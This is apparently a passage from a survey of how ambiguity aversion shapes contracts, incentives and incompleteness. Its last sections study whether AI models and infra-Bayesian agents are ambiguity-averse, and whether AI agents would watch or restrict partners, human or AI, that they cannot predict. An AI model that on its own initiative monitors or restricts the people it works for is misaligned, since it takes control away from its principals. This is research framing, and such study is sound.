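Kellner points out that a salesperson on such a contract may hide the second sale. If they can hide it, the principal does better to pay the same amount for some different outcomes, so both the hiding and the ambiguity make the contract simpler.

Ambiguity can also add a new term to a contract that would otherwise be linear. In a famous continuous-time model by Holmström and Milgrom (1987), the best contract pays a share of final output plus a constant. Mastrolia and Possamaï (2018), in *Moral Hazard under Ambiguity*, add ambiguity about how much output fluctuates along the way. Both parties fear the worst amount of fluctuation within the range they think possible. The best contract then generally has the form

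$$\text{pay}=z\,Y+\frac{\gamma}{2}\,Q+\text{a constant}$$

Here $Y$ is final output and $Q$ is, roughly, the sum of the squares of all the small changes in output along the way.

If the principal can observe effort, there are explicit formulas for $z$ and $\gamma$. Let $R_P$ and $R_A$ measure how much the principal and the hired agent dislike risk. The share $z$ is $R_P/(R_P+R_A)$. If their ranges overlap and the hired agent fears greater fluctuation than the principal, $\gamma$ is $R_A z^2$, which exactly compensates the hired agent for fluctuation. If the principal fears greater fluctuation, $\gamma$ is negative, and pay falls when output fluctuates.

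Suppose $R_P$ and $R_A$ are both 0.008, the hired agent fears more fluctuation, and the parties record output ten times. One project gains 10 each time, while another alternately gains 40 and loses 20. Both finish at 100, but the sum of squared changes is 1,000 for the first and 10,000 for the second, so the agent on the second project earns 9 more.

An ordinary linear contract is optimal only if both parties fear the same maximum fluctuation. If the ranges of fluctuation they consider possible don't overlap, the principal can use the contract to place ever-larger bets on fluctuation that seem certain to win, while the agent still expects to do no worse than the outside option. Mastrolia and Possamaï treat this as a warning about models in which nobody learns from what they see. They also find that when effort is hidden, the best contracts depend on both $Y$ and $Q$.

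### Which ambiguity makes contracts simple

Ambiguity favors simple contracts when the ambiguity is broad enough to make fine distinctions between outputs useless or dangerous. Carroll's principal can't rule out any gamble, so a contract that pays unusually well for one output may attract a gamble on that output. Carroll's theorem depends on this breadth and can fail if unknown actions must closely resemble known ones. Rigotti's newcomer can't judge how likely each output is, so a separate payment for each one costs more than it is worth. In Kellner's examples, by contrast, the ambiguity is uneven. People understand some actions or outcomes better than others, and the best contract shifts pay toward the ones they understand better.

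Ambiguity may favor fixed rates of pay without favoring a single measure of performance, because the best contract also depends on what affects costs and what the parties can measure. In an extension of Carroll's model, the principal knows a minimum cost for each action, and that minimum may depend on several measured quantities. The best contract then pays a fixed rate for each quantity. For example, if steady output costs more to produce than erratic output, pay may depend on the square of output as well as on output itself. Mastrolia and Possamaï's contract is similar, with fluctuation as the second quantity.

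All these contracts state exactly what the principal will pay, unlike contracts that principals make ambiguous on purpose or contracts that firms leave incomplete because of ambiguity, as in Mukerji's (1998) model.

The popularity of commissions and royalties is only weak evidence that principals fear unknown actions, since Holmström and Milgrom explain linear contracts without assuming ambiguity. The size of the share could be better evidence. In the first example, a principal who had to pay a share and knew that the agent could only work or idle would choose 27.8 percent, while one who feared unknown actions would choose 50 percent. Carroll therefore warns economists not to cite his theorem when they assume linear contracts in models where the principal knows every action.

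Even this test is difficult, because other models make conflicting predictions about how ambiguity affects incentives. In *Moral Hazard, Dynamic Incentives, and Ambiguous Perceptions* (Dumav, 2021), neither the principal nor the hired agent knows how quickly effort adds to output. The agent values pay less the more it depends on performance, which makes strong incentives expensive, so the best contract weakens them. But Dumav cites a model by Szydlowski (2012) in which a principal who is unsure how burdensome effort is for the agent offers excessively strong incentives.

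## Why parties leave contracts incomplete or vague

A contract can also be simple because it leaves things out. Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not cover some foreseeable circumstances or actions. Such gaps are puzzling because they expose the parties to the hold-up problem, in which one party makes an investment that is useful only in dealing with the other, who can then demand better terms.

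### The hold-up problem

Suppose a supplier can spend 80 on machinery that makes a part worth 100 to one buyer and nothing to anyone else. If the two bargain only after the supplier has spent the money, and they split the 100 evenly, the supplier gets 50 and loses 30. A supplier who foresees this loss doesn't invest, even though the investment would create a gain of 20.

A price agreed in advance would solve the problem if a court could tell whether the supplier had made the right part. Suppose instead that the court can check only whether the part earns an industry certificate that the buyer doesn't need. A part made with the new machinery earns the certificate half the time, but without the machinery the supplier can make only a useless part that never earns it. The buyer and supplier can still leave the price to later bargaining and agree in advance on a bonus of 80 if the part earns the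 certificate. The bonus adds 40 to the supplier's expected income, so the supplier invests and each side expects to gain 10.

### When each side fears the opposite

Mukerji (1998), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Incompleteness of Contractual Form*, argues that ambiguity aversion can lead parties to give up on contracts in which the payment varies with circumstances whose odds nobody knows.

Suppose the chance of a certificate is anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, and both sides follow the maxmin rule. The supplier's worst case is a chance of 0.3, so it needs a bonus of at least 100 to cover the shortfall of 30. The buyer's worst case is a chance of 0.7, so it won't agree to more than 71.4, and no bonus satisfies both.

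More generally, let the chance lie between $l$ and $h$, and let the bonus be $B$. The supplier counts on receiving only $lB$, while the buyer expects to pay $hB$. Their valuations of the deal therefore add up to

$$20-B\,(h-l)$$

The actual joint gain is 20 whatever the chance, because the bonus only moves money from one party to the other. An up-front payment can't close the gap, since it adds to one party's valuation exactly what it takes from the other's. A smaller bonus would narrow the gap, but then the supplier wouldn't invest.

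| Chance of a certificate | Lowest bonus at which the supplier invests | Highest bonus the buyer accepts | Joint gain as the two value it, at the lowest bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 60 | 100 | 20 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 66.7 | 90.9 | 13.3 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 75 | 83.3 | 5 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 100 | 71.4 | −20 |

In the last row, the parties do best by signing nothing, even though they could have described the certificate in a contract at no cost.

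The buyer and supplier could also merge. If the buyer owns the supplier, it spends 80 and receives 100, and the certificate no longer matters. According to a summary in *Contract structure for joint production* (Ryall and Sampson, 2015), Mukerji finds that such vertical integration can be strictly more efficient than a contract between separate firms. The example assumes that the owner can order the investment. Baldenius, in *Ownership, incentives, and the hold-up problem*, objects that managers inside a merged firm tend to maximize their own division's profit, so hold-up can continue between divisions. In his model, integration still helps because the owners weaken the managers' incentives, and the managers then bargain more cooperatively.

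Two parties with definite but different beliefs could also reject every bonus, if the supplier was sure the chance was 0.3 and the buyer was sure it was 0.7. They would, however, accept the reverse bet, in which the supplier pays the buyer if the part earns the certificate and the buyer pays the supplier if it doesn't. Ambiguity-averse parties would refuse both the bonus and the reverse bet, but an observer who sees only that the clause is missing can't tell which kind of parties wrote the contract.

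Parties may also leave clauses out because a fuller contract costs more to design. Beuve and Desrieux (2011), in *Reputation and the Dynamics of Contractual Incompleteness*, weigh this cost against the protection a fuller contract gives from hold-up, and add that a promise to renew the contract can protect a partner instead. Grant, Kline and Quiggin consider ambiguity in the wording. Parties who may read a clause differently may expect a costly dispute over it, and may then leave it out even if they are risk-averse and the clause would have shared risk between them.

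### Leaving the price open until the costs are in

Parties can also keep a contract but base less of the payment on advance estimates of cost. *Ambiguity Aversion and Cost-Plus Procurement Contracts* (Mukerji, 2003) compares fixed-price contracts with cost-plus contracts, in which the buyer pays the actual cost of the work plus a set fee. Only the fixed-price contract gives the contractor a reason to save money.

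Suppose a government wants a new radar with an expected cost of 100. The contractor could cut the cost by 15 through effort it would pay 5 to avoid. Without ambiguity, the contractor would accept a fixed price of 90, while the government would expect to pay 100 under a cost-plus contract with no fee. Now suppose the expected cost before any savings could be anywhere from 80 to 120. A maxmin contractor plans for 120 and won't accept a fixed price below 110. If the government uses the midpoint, it still expects to pay 100 under cost-plus, so it chooses cost-plus and gives up the savings to avoid paying for the contractor's caution. But if the government also follows the maxmin rule, it plans for a cost-plus bill of 120 and prefers the fixed price. Mukerji likewise finds that ambiguity favors cost-plus contracts only if the contractor is more ambiguity-averse than the buyer.

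Mukerji cites figures for 1960, when about 93 percent of the US Navy's research and development contracts by value reimbursed the contractor's costs, compared with 17 percent of its production contracts. Risk aversion could explain this pattern too, but he points out that most of these contracts are small and many go to large corporations, which have little reason to fear the risk. Another theory is that contractors know more than the government about costs. He thinks this fits later stages better, because nobody knows much at the start of a project.

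### Leaving room to reward and punish

Bernheim and Whinston's *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity* (1998) explains gaps in contracts without assuming ambiguity aversion. If a court can't verify some parts of a deal, the parties may do better to leave open other parts that it could verify. The "strategic ambiguity" of the title is deliberate vagueness that gives each party discretion to respond to what the other does, even if it already knows what that will be.

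For example, suppose good work costs a seller 6 and is worth 20 to a buyer, while bad work costs the seller nothing and is worth nothing to the buyer. Courts can enforce a price but not quality. The relationship has a 50% chance of continuing after each round, and either party ends it if the other cheats.

If the contract fixes the price at $P$, a seller who cheats earns $P$ once, while an honest seller earns $P-6$ each round, for two rounds on average. Honesty pays only if $2(P-6)\ge P$, so the price must be at least 12. If the contract leaves the price open, the buyer can refuse to pay for bad work, so any price of at least 6 gives the seller a reason to do good work. The buyer might refuse to pay for good work too, but would then lose future trade worth $20-P$ on average, so the seller can trust the buyer to pay up to 10. A buyer who would never pay 12 can therefore get good work only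 if the contract leaves the price open.

Wu and Roe (2007), in *Discretionary Latitude and Relational Contracting*, tested the idea by having buyers and sellers trade over many rounds under four sets of rules:

| What the rules enforced | What the buyer could do after seeing the quality | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Price and quality | Nothing | Highest |
| Neither | Pay any price | Second |
| A minimum price | Add a bonus | Third |
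| Price only | Stop buying from the seller | Lowest |

Full enforcement worked best, but when nobody could enforce quality, it was better not to enforce the price either. Without prompting, buyers paid bonuses to sellers who kept their word and cut the pay of those who didn't, and sellers correctly expected the cuts.

When only the price was enforceable, buyers paid generously and cared a great deal about whom they traded with. Prices and trading patterns were closer to those under full enforcement when nothing was enforceable. Buyers can therefore become attached to familiar sellers simply because choosing the seller is their only way to control quality.

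In another line of experiments, building on Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), buyers choose between rigid and flexible contracts. A rigid contract fixes the price, so there may be no trade if the seller's costs turn out to be high. A flexible one leaves room to adjust the price, but a disappointed seller may deliver lower quality. A later version made the chance of high costs ambiguous. Ambiguity made both sides more pessimistic when contracts were incomplete, and their choices showed ambiguity aversion. An ambiguity-averse buyer has something to fear from either contract, so this doesn't mean that ambiguity favors flexibility.

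### Prescribing actions or prescribing results

Firms that work together can write down what each must do or what each must deliver. Ryall and Sampson find that firms prefer to specify what each must deliver, although they should prefer to prescribe actions if ambiguity makes them want to restrict their partners.

In their example, each of two firms delivers either a good or a poor component for a joint product. If both components are good, each firm earns 25. If only one is good, the firm that delivered it earns 14 and the other earns 37.5. If both are poor, each earns 15. Each firm chooses between two methods, which we can call custom and standard design. One type of firm delivers a good component 90 percent of the time with custom design and 5 percent of the time with standard design. The other type delivers one 5 percent of the time with custom design and 50 percent of the time with standard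 design. A firm knows its own type but may not know its partner's.

A court makes any firm that breaks the contract compensate a partner that kept it, if the partner earned less than it would have expected had both complied. The contract itself sets no penalties. The table shows the expected payoff of a firm that is good at custom design.

| What the firm knows about its partner | No contract | Contract requires custom design | Contract requires a good component |
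|---|---|---|---|
| Good at custom design | 16.0 | 25.0 | 24.1 or 25.3 |
| 90 percent likely to be good at custom design | 16.0 | 24.3 | 25.0 |
| Nothing (maxmin) | 16.0 | 14.7 | 24.6 |

If the firms know each other well, prescribing the method is best. A contract that requires a good component is slightly worse, because one firm gains by using the wrong method and paying damages. If a firm knows nothing about its partner, prescribing custom design is worse than having no contract, since it may force the partner to use the method it is bad at. Requiring a good component lets the partner, who knows which method works, choose it.

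Such a contract also protects the firm through what Ryall and Sampson call ambiguity insurance. Suppose each type of partner uses its better method. Without damages, the firm expects 25.0 from a partner who is good at custom design and 20.2 from the other type, so a maxmin firm values the deal at 20.2. Under a contract for results, a partner who delivers a poor component must pay the firm damages if the firm's own component is good. The firm then expects 24.6 from the weaker type, so the partner's type barely matters. If the contract prescribes a method instead, a partner who follows it owes nothing, even if the component is poor.

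These firms value the damages because the payments make up for not knowing the partner's type. They care only about average earnings, unlike people who buy ordinary insurance because they dislike risk. If both types were equally likely to deliver good components, the damages would no longer have this benefit, but a risk-averse firm would still want them as insurance.

Banning a partner's worst action was attractive in the earlier examples because the player knew what each action would yield. When the player doesn't know this, restricting the partner's methods may do harm. Requiring a result still helps, but only if a court can check the result and assess damages accurately, and the partner can pay them.

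Ryall and Sampson wanted to explain why firms in technology alliances were more likely to prescribe actions, and less likely to prescribe deliverables, when they had worked together before. The model fits this pattern, but ambiguity aversion may not be the reason, because contracts for results also do better in the second row of the table, where the firm knows the odds.

### Profiting from a hired agent's caution

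A principal may also make a contract vague to exploit the hired agent's dislike of ambiguity. Dütting, Feldman and colleagues (2024), in *Ambiguous Contracts*, model a vague contract as a set of possible payment rules. The agent doesn't know which rule will apply and judges each action by the rule that pays least for it. The principal, a court or chance later determines which rule applies. Real examples might include a duty to use "superior materials" or a university's demand for excellent research.

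One of their examples, with the numbers multiplied by 100, could describe a prospector. The prospector can search the hills, which costs 25 and finds gold half the time, or the river, which also costs 25 and finds silver half the time. Searching both thoroughly costs 75 and always finds either gold or silver, with equal probability. Either is worth 200 to the principal.

The best clear contract pays 100 for either metal. The vague contract pays 150 for one metal and nothing for the other, without specifying which. The table shows what the prospector expects to earn after costs.

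| Search | Clear contract | Vague, if only gold pays | Vague, if only silver pays | Vague, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hills | 25 | 50 | −25 | −25 |
| River | 25 | −25 | 50 | −25 |
| Both | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under either contract, the prospector searches both places (as before, an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers). The clear contract costs the principal 100 and leaves a profit of 100, while the vague one costs 75 on average and leaves 125. The prospector could earn more by searching just the hills if gold turned out to be the metal that pays, but fears that it won't be. The threat of the other metal being chosen is credible because the principal pays the same on average under either rule. Insurers that keep their audit rates secret benefit similarly from policyholders' caution.

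Dütting and colleagues show that if no outcome causes the principal a loss, a vague contract can earn the principal up to $n-1$ times as much profit as the best clear contract, where $n$ is the number of actions the hired agent can take. With only two actions, vagueness gains nothing. Vagueness sometimes makes both sides better off, because it makes it worthwhile for the principal to ask for more valuable work.

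The payment rules that make up the best vague contract are simple. Each needs to pay for only one outcome. If pay must not fall as output rises, each needs only a single bonus for output above some threshold. When more costly actions always make better outcomes relatively more likely, the contract needs only two rules. Dütting and colleagues compare this to an assistant professor who expects a good record to bring one promotion and an outstanding record another, without knowing exactly where either threshold lies.

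In other cases, the principal may need nearly as many rules as the hired agent has actions, which would be hard to put into a real contract. *Succinct Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and Rashti, 2025) therefore limits the number of rules. Each rule has to discourage some of the alternatives to the action the principal wants. In one example with three alternatives, the principal earns 1.33 with three rules, one against each alternative. With two rules, one has to discourage two alternatives, which costs more, so the principal earns 1.11. The best clear contract earns the principal 1. In the worst case, having one rule fewer than needed cuts the principal's profit in half. Finding the best contract with a limited number of rules can also be computationally intractable.

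The gain depends on the prospector being very cautious. Suppose the prospector instead puts a weight $\alpha$ on the worst rule and the rest on the best. If $\alpha$ is at least two thirds, the principal still earns 125. Below that, the principal has to raise the bonus to $100/\alpha$ and earns $200-50/\alpha$. The profit is about 109 at a weight of 0.55, which is similar to the weights Dembo and colleagues estimated for choices between assets, and at 0.5 the principal gains nothing from being vague.

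### How a hired agent can escape

Even a maxmin prospector can do better under the vague contract by flipping a coin to choose between the hills and the river. The prospector then finds gold a quarter of the time and silver a quarter of the time, and so earns 37.5 on average whichever metal is rewarded. Subtracting the cost of 25 leaves 12.5, compared with nothing from searching both places. To get this prospector to search both, the principal would again have to pay 100 on average. Dütting and colleagues prove that vagueness never benefits the principal if the agent can randomize in this way.

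But the coin flip works only if the prospector regards it as protection and still follows the result after seeing it, as in the matching-pennies games. Theorists disagree about whether flipping a coin in one's head removes ambiguity. Dütting and colleagues' main results apply to people for whom it doesn't.

Agents can also protect themselves by accepting only linear contracts. If a contract leaves it unclear whether the agent will get 30 or 50 percent of output, the worst case is 30 percent whatever the agent does. The agent therefore behaves as they would under a clear contract for 30 percent, and the principal gains nothing from the vagueness. The prospector's worst case, by contrast, depends on where they search, because the rule that is worst for someone searching the hills is best for someone searching the river.

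Dütting and colleagues prove that a class of contracts is immune to this kind of exploitation exactly when, for any two contracts in it, one pays at least as much as the other for every outcome. Linear contracts meet this condition as long as output is never negative. Contracts that combine a fixed payment with a share of output can violate it. For example, a wage of 50 plus 10 percent of output pays more than a plain 60 percent share when output is below 100 and less when it is above. A principal who fears the agent's unknown actions may choose a linear contract for its guarantee, but here the agent, or a regulator acting for them, has reason to insist on one.

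## Whether AI systems are averse to ambiguity

An AI agent that buys services from other agents or shares work with them has to deal with partners it can't predict, just as people and firms do. It could be ambiguity-averse because language models learn from human writing and may pick up human caution about unknown odds. Or a designer may build the caution in by having the system choose according to something like the maxmin rule.

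### Urn questions for language models

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, gave language models a choice between two urns. One held 25 red balls and 25 black, and the other held 50 balls in an unspecified mix. Drawing a red ball from the chosen urn won a prize, such as $30. The researchers varied the size of the prize and the order of the options, and tested small and mid-sized models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families.

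Most of the models chose the known urn nearly every time, far more often than people do. Yet when the odds were known, models that reasoned step by step before answering came close to maximizing their expected winnings. One version of Olmo 3 chose mostly by the order in which the options appeared, which made it seem indifferent to ambiguity.

The models' near-unanimous choice of the known urn may not reflect a strong preference. Both urns paid the same prize, so a model that treated red as equally likely in each would lose nothing by always choosing the known one. Tak and colleagues also had the models produce the most likely next word, which can turn a slight leaning into a unanimous result. Such a preference can be weak in people too. Most of Kelsey and le Roux's students, for example, gave up the known odds once keeping them cost 5 percent of the prize.

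The models could also bet only on red, so one that expected the unknown urn to be short of red balls would have made the same choice. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, avoided this problem by having models choose an urn for a $20 bet on red and then for a $20 bet on black. A model that expected the unknown urn to be short of red should choose that urn for the bet on black. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B each answered 100 times and chose the known urn for both colors every time. Expecting a shortage of one color can't explain that, but a habit of choosing the known urn when both urns seem equally good still could.

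Bini and colleagues also asked five other questions about preferences, such as loss aversion and impatience. Across all six questions, the newer large models gave the typical human answer about 27 percentage points more often than their predecessors. Their answers to questions about probability and statistics were more rational. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more like those of humans. All the models in both studies came out before 2026, so the results may not hold for current ones.

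### How wording and mood change the answers

Experiments suggest that sadness makes people less averse to ambiguity. Tak and colleagues tried to produce the same effect in models by either telling the model to play a sad person or adding a numerical pattern associated with sad text to its internal activity. In the smallest Qwen3 model, the instruction slightly increased ambiguity aversion, while the added pattern reduced it, especially when the prize was large. The pattern also reduced it in the Olmo 3 model that reasoned before answering, but a larger Qwen3 model responded erratically. Since two ways of inducing the same mood had opposite effects on the smallest Qwen3 model, its answers probably don't come from a stable attitude toward ambiguity.

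Bini and colleagues found smaller effects from assigning the models a role. Telling them to answer as a rational investor who maximizes expected utility raised the share of rational answers to the preference questions by about 4 percentage points, and telling them to answer as an ordinary retail investor lowered it by about as much. These are averages over twelve models and all the preference questions, so the effect on the urn question alone may have been different.

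The researchers tried to make the models more rational by adding a summary of well-known human biases to the rational-investor instruction and telling the models to avoid them. The share of rational answers on three questions about risk then fell by 29 percentage points, so describing the biases seems to have encouraged them.

### A preference or a remembered answer

Ellsberg's urns are a textbook example, and textbooks usually add that most people choose the urn with known odds. Bini and colleagues' question closely follows Ellsberg's, so a model that chooses that urn may be completing a familiar passage rather than showing an aversion to ambiguity.

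Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, show how readily models copy reported behavior. They asked GPT-4o whether it would accept coin flips that could win $6 or lose an amount that varied, and estimated from its answers how heavily it weighed losses relative to gains. When it had read no abstract, it weighed losses 1.09 times as heavily as gains. This ratio was 1.79 after it read the abstract of a paper that reported a ratio of 1.96 in people, and 1.04 after it read an abstract that reported 1.07.

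GPT-4o had instructions to use only the information in the abstract, which encourages copying. But models also copied the results of an invented experiment without that instruction, and it made almost no difference whether the experiment had 43 or 10,583 participants. This evidence concerns loss aversion and text the models had just received, so it doesn't prove that their urn answers come from textbooks. But it does make a textbook question a poor way to find out what a model prefers.

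Copying became less common when it lowered the expected payoff. In another of Yechiam and Tarabeih's experiments, models learned that people favor one of two equally valuable currencies. They then chose between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 units of one or the other. When the sure amount was also 10, 37.5 percent of the simulated participants took it only if it was in the popular currency. When it was 5, half the lottery's expected payoff, only 17 percent did.

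A better urn test would therefore make the cautious choice cost money and include cases where the textbook answer is clearly wrong. Suppose the known urn holds 50 red balls out of 100 and pays $20 for red. The table shows which urn each type of chooser would take if utility equals payoff.

| Red balls in the unknown urn, out of 100 | Prize for red from it | Maxmin | Midpoint | Repeats the textbook answer |
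|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | $20 | known | either | known |
| 0 to 100 | $22 | known | unknown | known |
| 40 to 60 | $30 | unknown | unknown | known |
| 60 to 100 | $20 | unknown | unknown | known |

In the last two rows, even a maxmin chooser takes the unknown urn, because its lowest expected payoff is $12 and the known urn's is $10. A model that still chose the known urn would be repeating a memorized answer or misreading the question. An experimenter could also drop the urns and have models repeatedly divide a budget among assets, as Dembo and colleagues did with people. That task has no famous answer, and a subject who avoids the ambiguous assets gives up possible earnings. If a model remained cautious under these changes, it would matter little in practice that it had learned its caution from human text.

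### Why consistent choices don't settle the question

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, came closer to such a test by having GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose among 30 urn gambles with varying degrees of ambiguity. He measured how closely their choices followed expected utility. In his model, the probability of choosing gamble $r$ from a menu is

$$P(r)=\frac{e^{kU_r}}{\sum_s e^{kU_s}}$$

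Here $U_r$ is the gamble's expected utility and $k$ is the chooser's sensitivity to it. If $k$ is 0, the choice is random. As $k$ grows, the chooser picks the best gamble more reliably.

GPT-4o's sensitivity was about 110 when the researcher set the randomness of its output to zero and about 52 at the highest setting. If two gambles differ in expected utility by 0.02 on Helzner's scale, GPT-4o would pick the better one 90 percent of the time at zero randomness and 74 percent of the time at the highest setting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sensitivity did not clearly decline as randomness increased, but its results were too noisy to rule out a decline.

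Helzner warns that a model with high sensitivity can still be ambiguity-averse, even though ambiguity aversion violates expected utility. His method infers beliefs from choices and can fit a separate belief to every gamble. If a model refuses to bet on either red or black from an urn whose mix of the two colors is unknown, the method can assign a low chance of winning to both bets, even though one of the colors must come up. The ambiguity aversion would then look like pessimism, and the sensitivity could still be high. To detect ambiguity aversion, a researcher would need a choice model that measures attitude toward ambiguity separately.

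### From urns to partners

All these questions involve urns and imaginary prizes. An AI agent's answers may not reliably predict how it would choose between a contractor it has used before and a new one when the success of its task is at stake. The students in Li and colleagues' study were averse to ambiguity about cards but not about other students' choices. A model that learned its caution from people might make the same distinction, or it might be cautious about everything.

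Matching probabilities, which separate doubts about a partner from aversion to ambiguity, would work for AI agents as well as people. An experimenter could offer an AI agent bets for and against a new partner delivering working code. The experimenter would then have to check that the attitude to ambiguity measured by these bets predicts which partner the agent hires, because an agent may not act on the job as it does when answering questions about bets.

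### Building the caution in

Infra-Bayesianism, which the AI safety researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, makes ambiguity aversion part of an agent's design. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis about its environment and averages over the hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian agent does this only where it has grounds for the probabilities, and otherwise keeps a set of hypotheses and applies the maxmin rule to them.

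Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain why proponents want infra-Bayesian agents. The strongest guarantees for Bayesian learning require the true environment to be among the agent's hypotheses. But the real world contains the agent itself, as well as people and other AI systems that may be as complex as it is, so no manageable list of hypotheses can include an exact description of the world. A Bayesian agent that lacks the true hypothesis may become confident in a false one. Other agents may also anticipate its behavior and respond to it, as drivers do once they know how cautious a self-driving car is.

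A set of hypotheses can be correct without describing the environment in full. "This partner cooperates at least 30 percent of the time" may be true even if the agent doesn't know how the partner makes decisions, and the agent can base a guarantee on it. But the agent can't rely on that guarantee if the set is wrong, for example because the partner cooperates only 10 percent of the time.

Infra-Bayesianism also has its own rule for handling news. In the earlier urn example, the maxmin player who had bought a bet on yellow dropped the plan to bet on black after hearing that the ball wasn't yellow. An infra-Bayesian agent sticks to the plan, because it continues to count what it would have won if the ball had been yellow. Let $q$ be the unknown chance of black, so that yellow has a chance of $\tfrac23-q$. Leaving out the price of the yellow bet, the agent compares

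$$V(\text{red})=\min_q\left[\tfrac{10}{3}+10\left(\tfrac23-q\right)\right]=\tfrac{10}{3},\qquad V(\text{black})=\min_q\left[10q+10\left(\tfrac23-q\right)\right]=\tfrac{20}{3}$$

and bets on black. Hanany and colleagues' modified version of Bayes's rule serves the same purpose. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's complaint about money already spent still applies, since an agent that hadn't bought the yellow bet would choose red.

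### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

Aryal and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian agent and compared it with Bayesian ones. They measured each agent's regret, meaning how much less it earned than the best policy would have.

In one test, an infra-Bayesian agent repeatedly chose between two slot machines that paid 1 or nothing. The first paid with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and a possibly hostile mechanism could change the probabilities within those ranges every round. The agent always played the second machine, which guaranteed it an average of at least 0.4. Its regret could be at most 0.3 a round, compared with 0.5 for a Bayesian agent convinced that the first machine was better. But Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent that considered all the permitted probabilities equally likely would also have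 played the second machine. The test therefore shows the harm a bad starting belief can do.

The infra-Bayesian agent wouldn't switch even if the first machine kept paying more. Aryal and colleagues defend this on the grounds that a hostile mechanism could be luring the agent. The same rule would produce the loyalty to familiar partners that the theory predicts. If the first machine paid with a known probability of 0.45, the agent would play it forever, although the midpoint for the second machine is 0.6.

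In a test where the agents could learn, one machine paid with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agents didn't know which was which. In "risky" worlds, each play of the better machine also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent applied the maxmin rule to whether the world was risky and ordinary probabilities to everything else.

| Actual share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a loss of 1,000 |
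|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with badly wrong beliefs, but no better than one with correct beliefs. When nearly all worlds were safe, its caution led to about a hundred times as much regret as the Bayesian agent had.

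A Bayesian agent could have avoided disaster without very accurate beliefs. The regret figures imply that each play of the better machine in a risky world had a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000. If the agent thinks the world is risky with probability $r$, that machine is worth $0.7-10r$ a play and the other is worth 0.3. An agent that considers only the next play therefore avoids the better machine once $r$ exceeds 4 percent. A designer could get much of the same protection by giving a Bayesian agent even a modest prior probability that the world is risky.

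The closest thing to a partner in these experiments is a predictor. The agent could take only a closed box, or also take a second box that held $1. The closed box held $10 if the predictor had expected the agent to take only that box, and was otherwise empty. Taking only the closed box earns more on average if the predictor is right more than 55 percent of the time, and the infra-Bayesian agent chose correctly at every level of accuracy. But it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it faced no ambiguity. It succeeded because its design lets payoffs depend on its policy as well as on its actions.

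The predictor follows a fixed formula and has nothing to gain or lose, unlike a partner who might cheat, learn or build a reputation. The agent also makes only one-step decisions with a handful of possible outcomes, and can't pay to inspect the machines or disable the dangerous one. These experiments therefore don't show how an infra-Bayesian agent would treat a partner over a long relationship.

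## Whether AI agents would watch or restrict partners they cannot predict

An AI agent that dislikes ambiguity won't necessarily watch its partners more closely or limit what they can do. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. The AI agent is ambiguity-averse.
2. It can't put a probability on what its human or AI partners will do.
3. It is able to monitor or restrict them.
4. Monitoring or restricting them serves it better than withdrawing, hedging or asking someone.
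5. Nothing in its training or values stops it.

If each of the five premises had an independent 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about one third. But even if a premise were false, an AI agent might still monitor its partners for other reasons, such as expecting them to make mistakes.

The evidence for the first premise is weak. Language models that choose the urn with known odds may only be repeating a textbook answer. Infra-Bayesian agents are cautious by design, but experimenters haven't yet tested them on partners who might cheat.

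It is easier to argue that AI agents can't see what their partners are doing than that they face ambiguity about it. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that an AI agent supervising others can read only a limited amount of text at once, that checking intermediate work takes a lot of resources, and that sub-agents may reveal only what suits them. But hidden work doesn't always create ambiguity, because a supervisor that has given a thousand similar jobs to the same model may have a good estimate of its failure rate, just as a bank can estimate how often shopkeepers default. Ambiguity is more likely when the partner is new, the task is unusual or a developer has just updated the model.

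### Checking teammates in an escape room

In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measured how much language models would give up to check each other's work. Four players had to escape from a room using a password made up of the answers to four arithmetic puzzles. Each player knew only its own puzzle. It could see who had endorsed an answer to each of the other puzzles, but not the answer itself.

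Every player started with four coins. In each round it could pass, pay a coin to see another player's puzzle and solve it, or volunteer a password. A correct password freed everyone still alive, and they kept their remaining coins, while a wrong one killed the volunteer. If nobody volunteered, one player died at random, so players could not guarantee their safety by passing.

Three of the players were copies of the model under test. The fourth followed a script, so Chen could decide when its answers were wrong. The others were never told about its mistakes and had to infer them from conflicting endorsements or a volunteer's death.

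Some models check more than others whatever their teammates do. To allow for this, Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games. The table shows the average total number of checks the three copies made per game.

| Model | No memory | Memory, fourth player always right | Change | Memory, fourth player wrong in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 2.11 |
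| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 2.32 |
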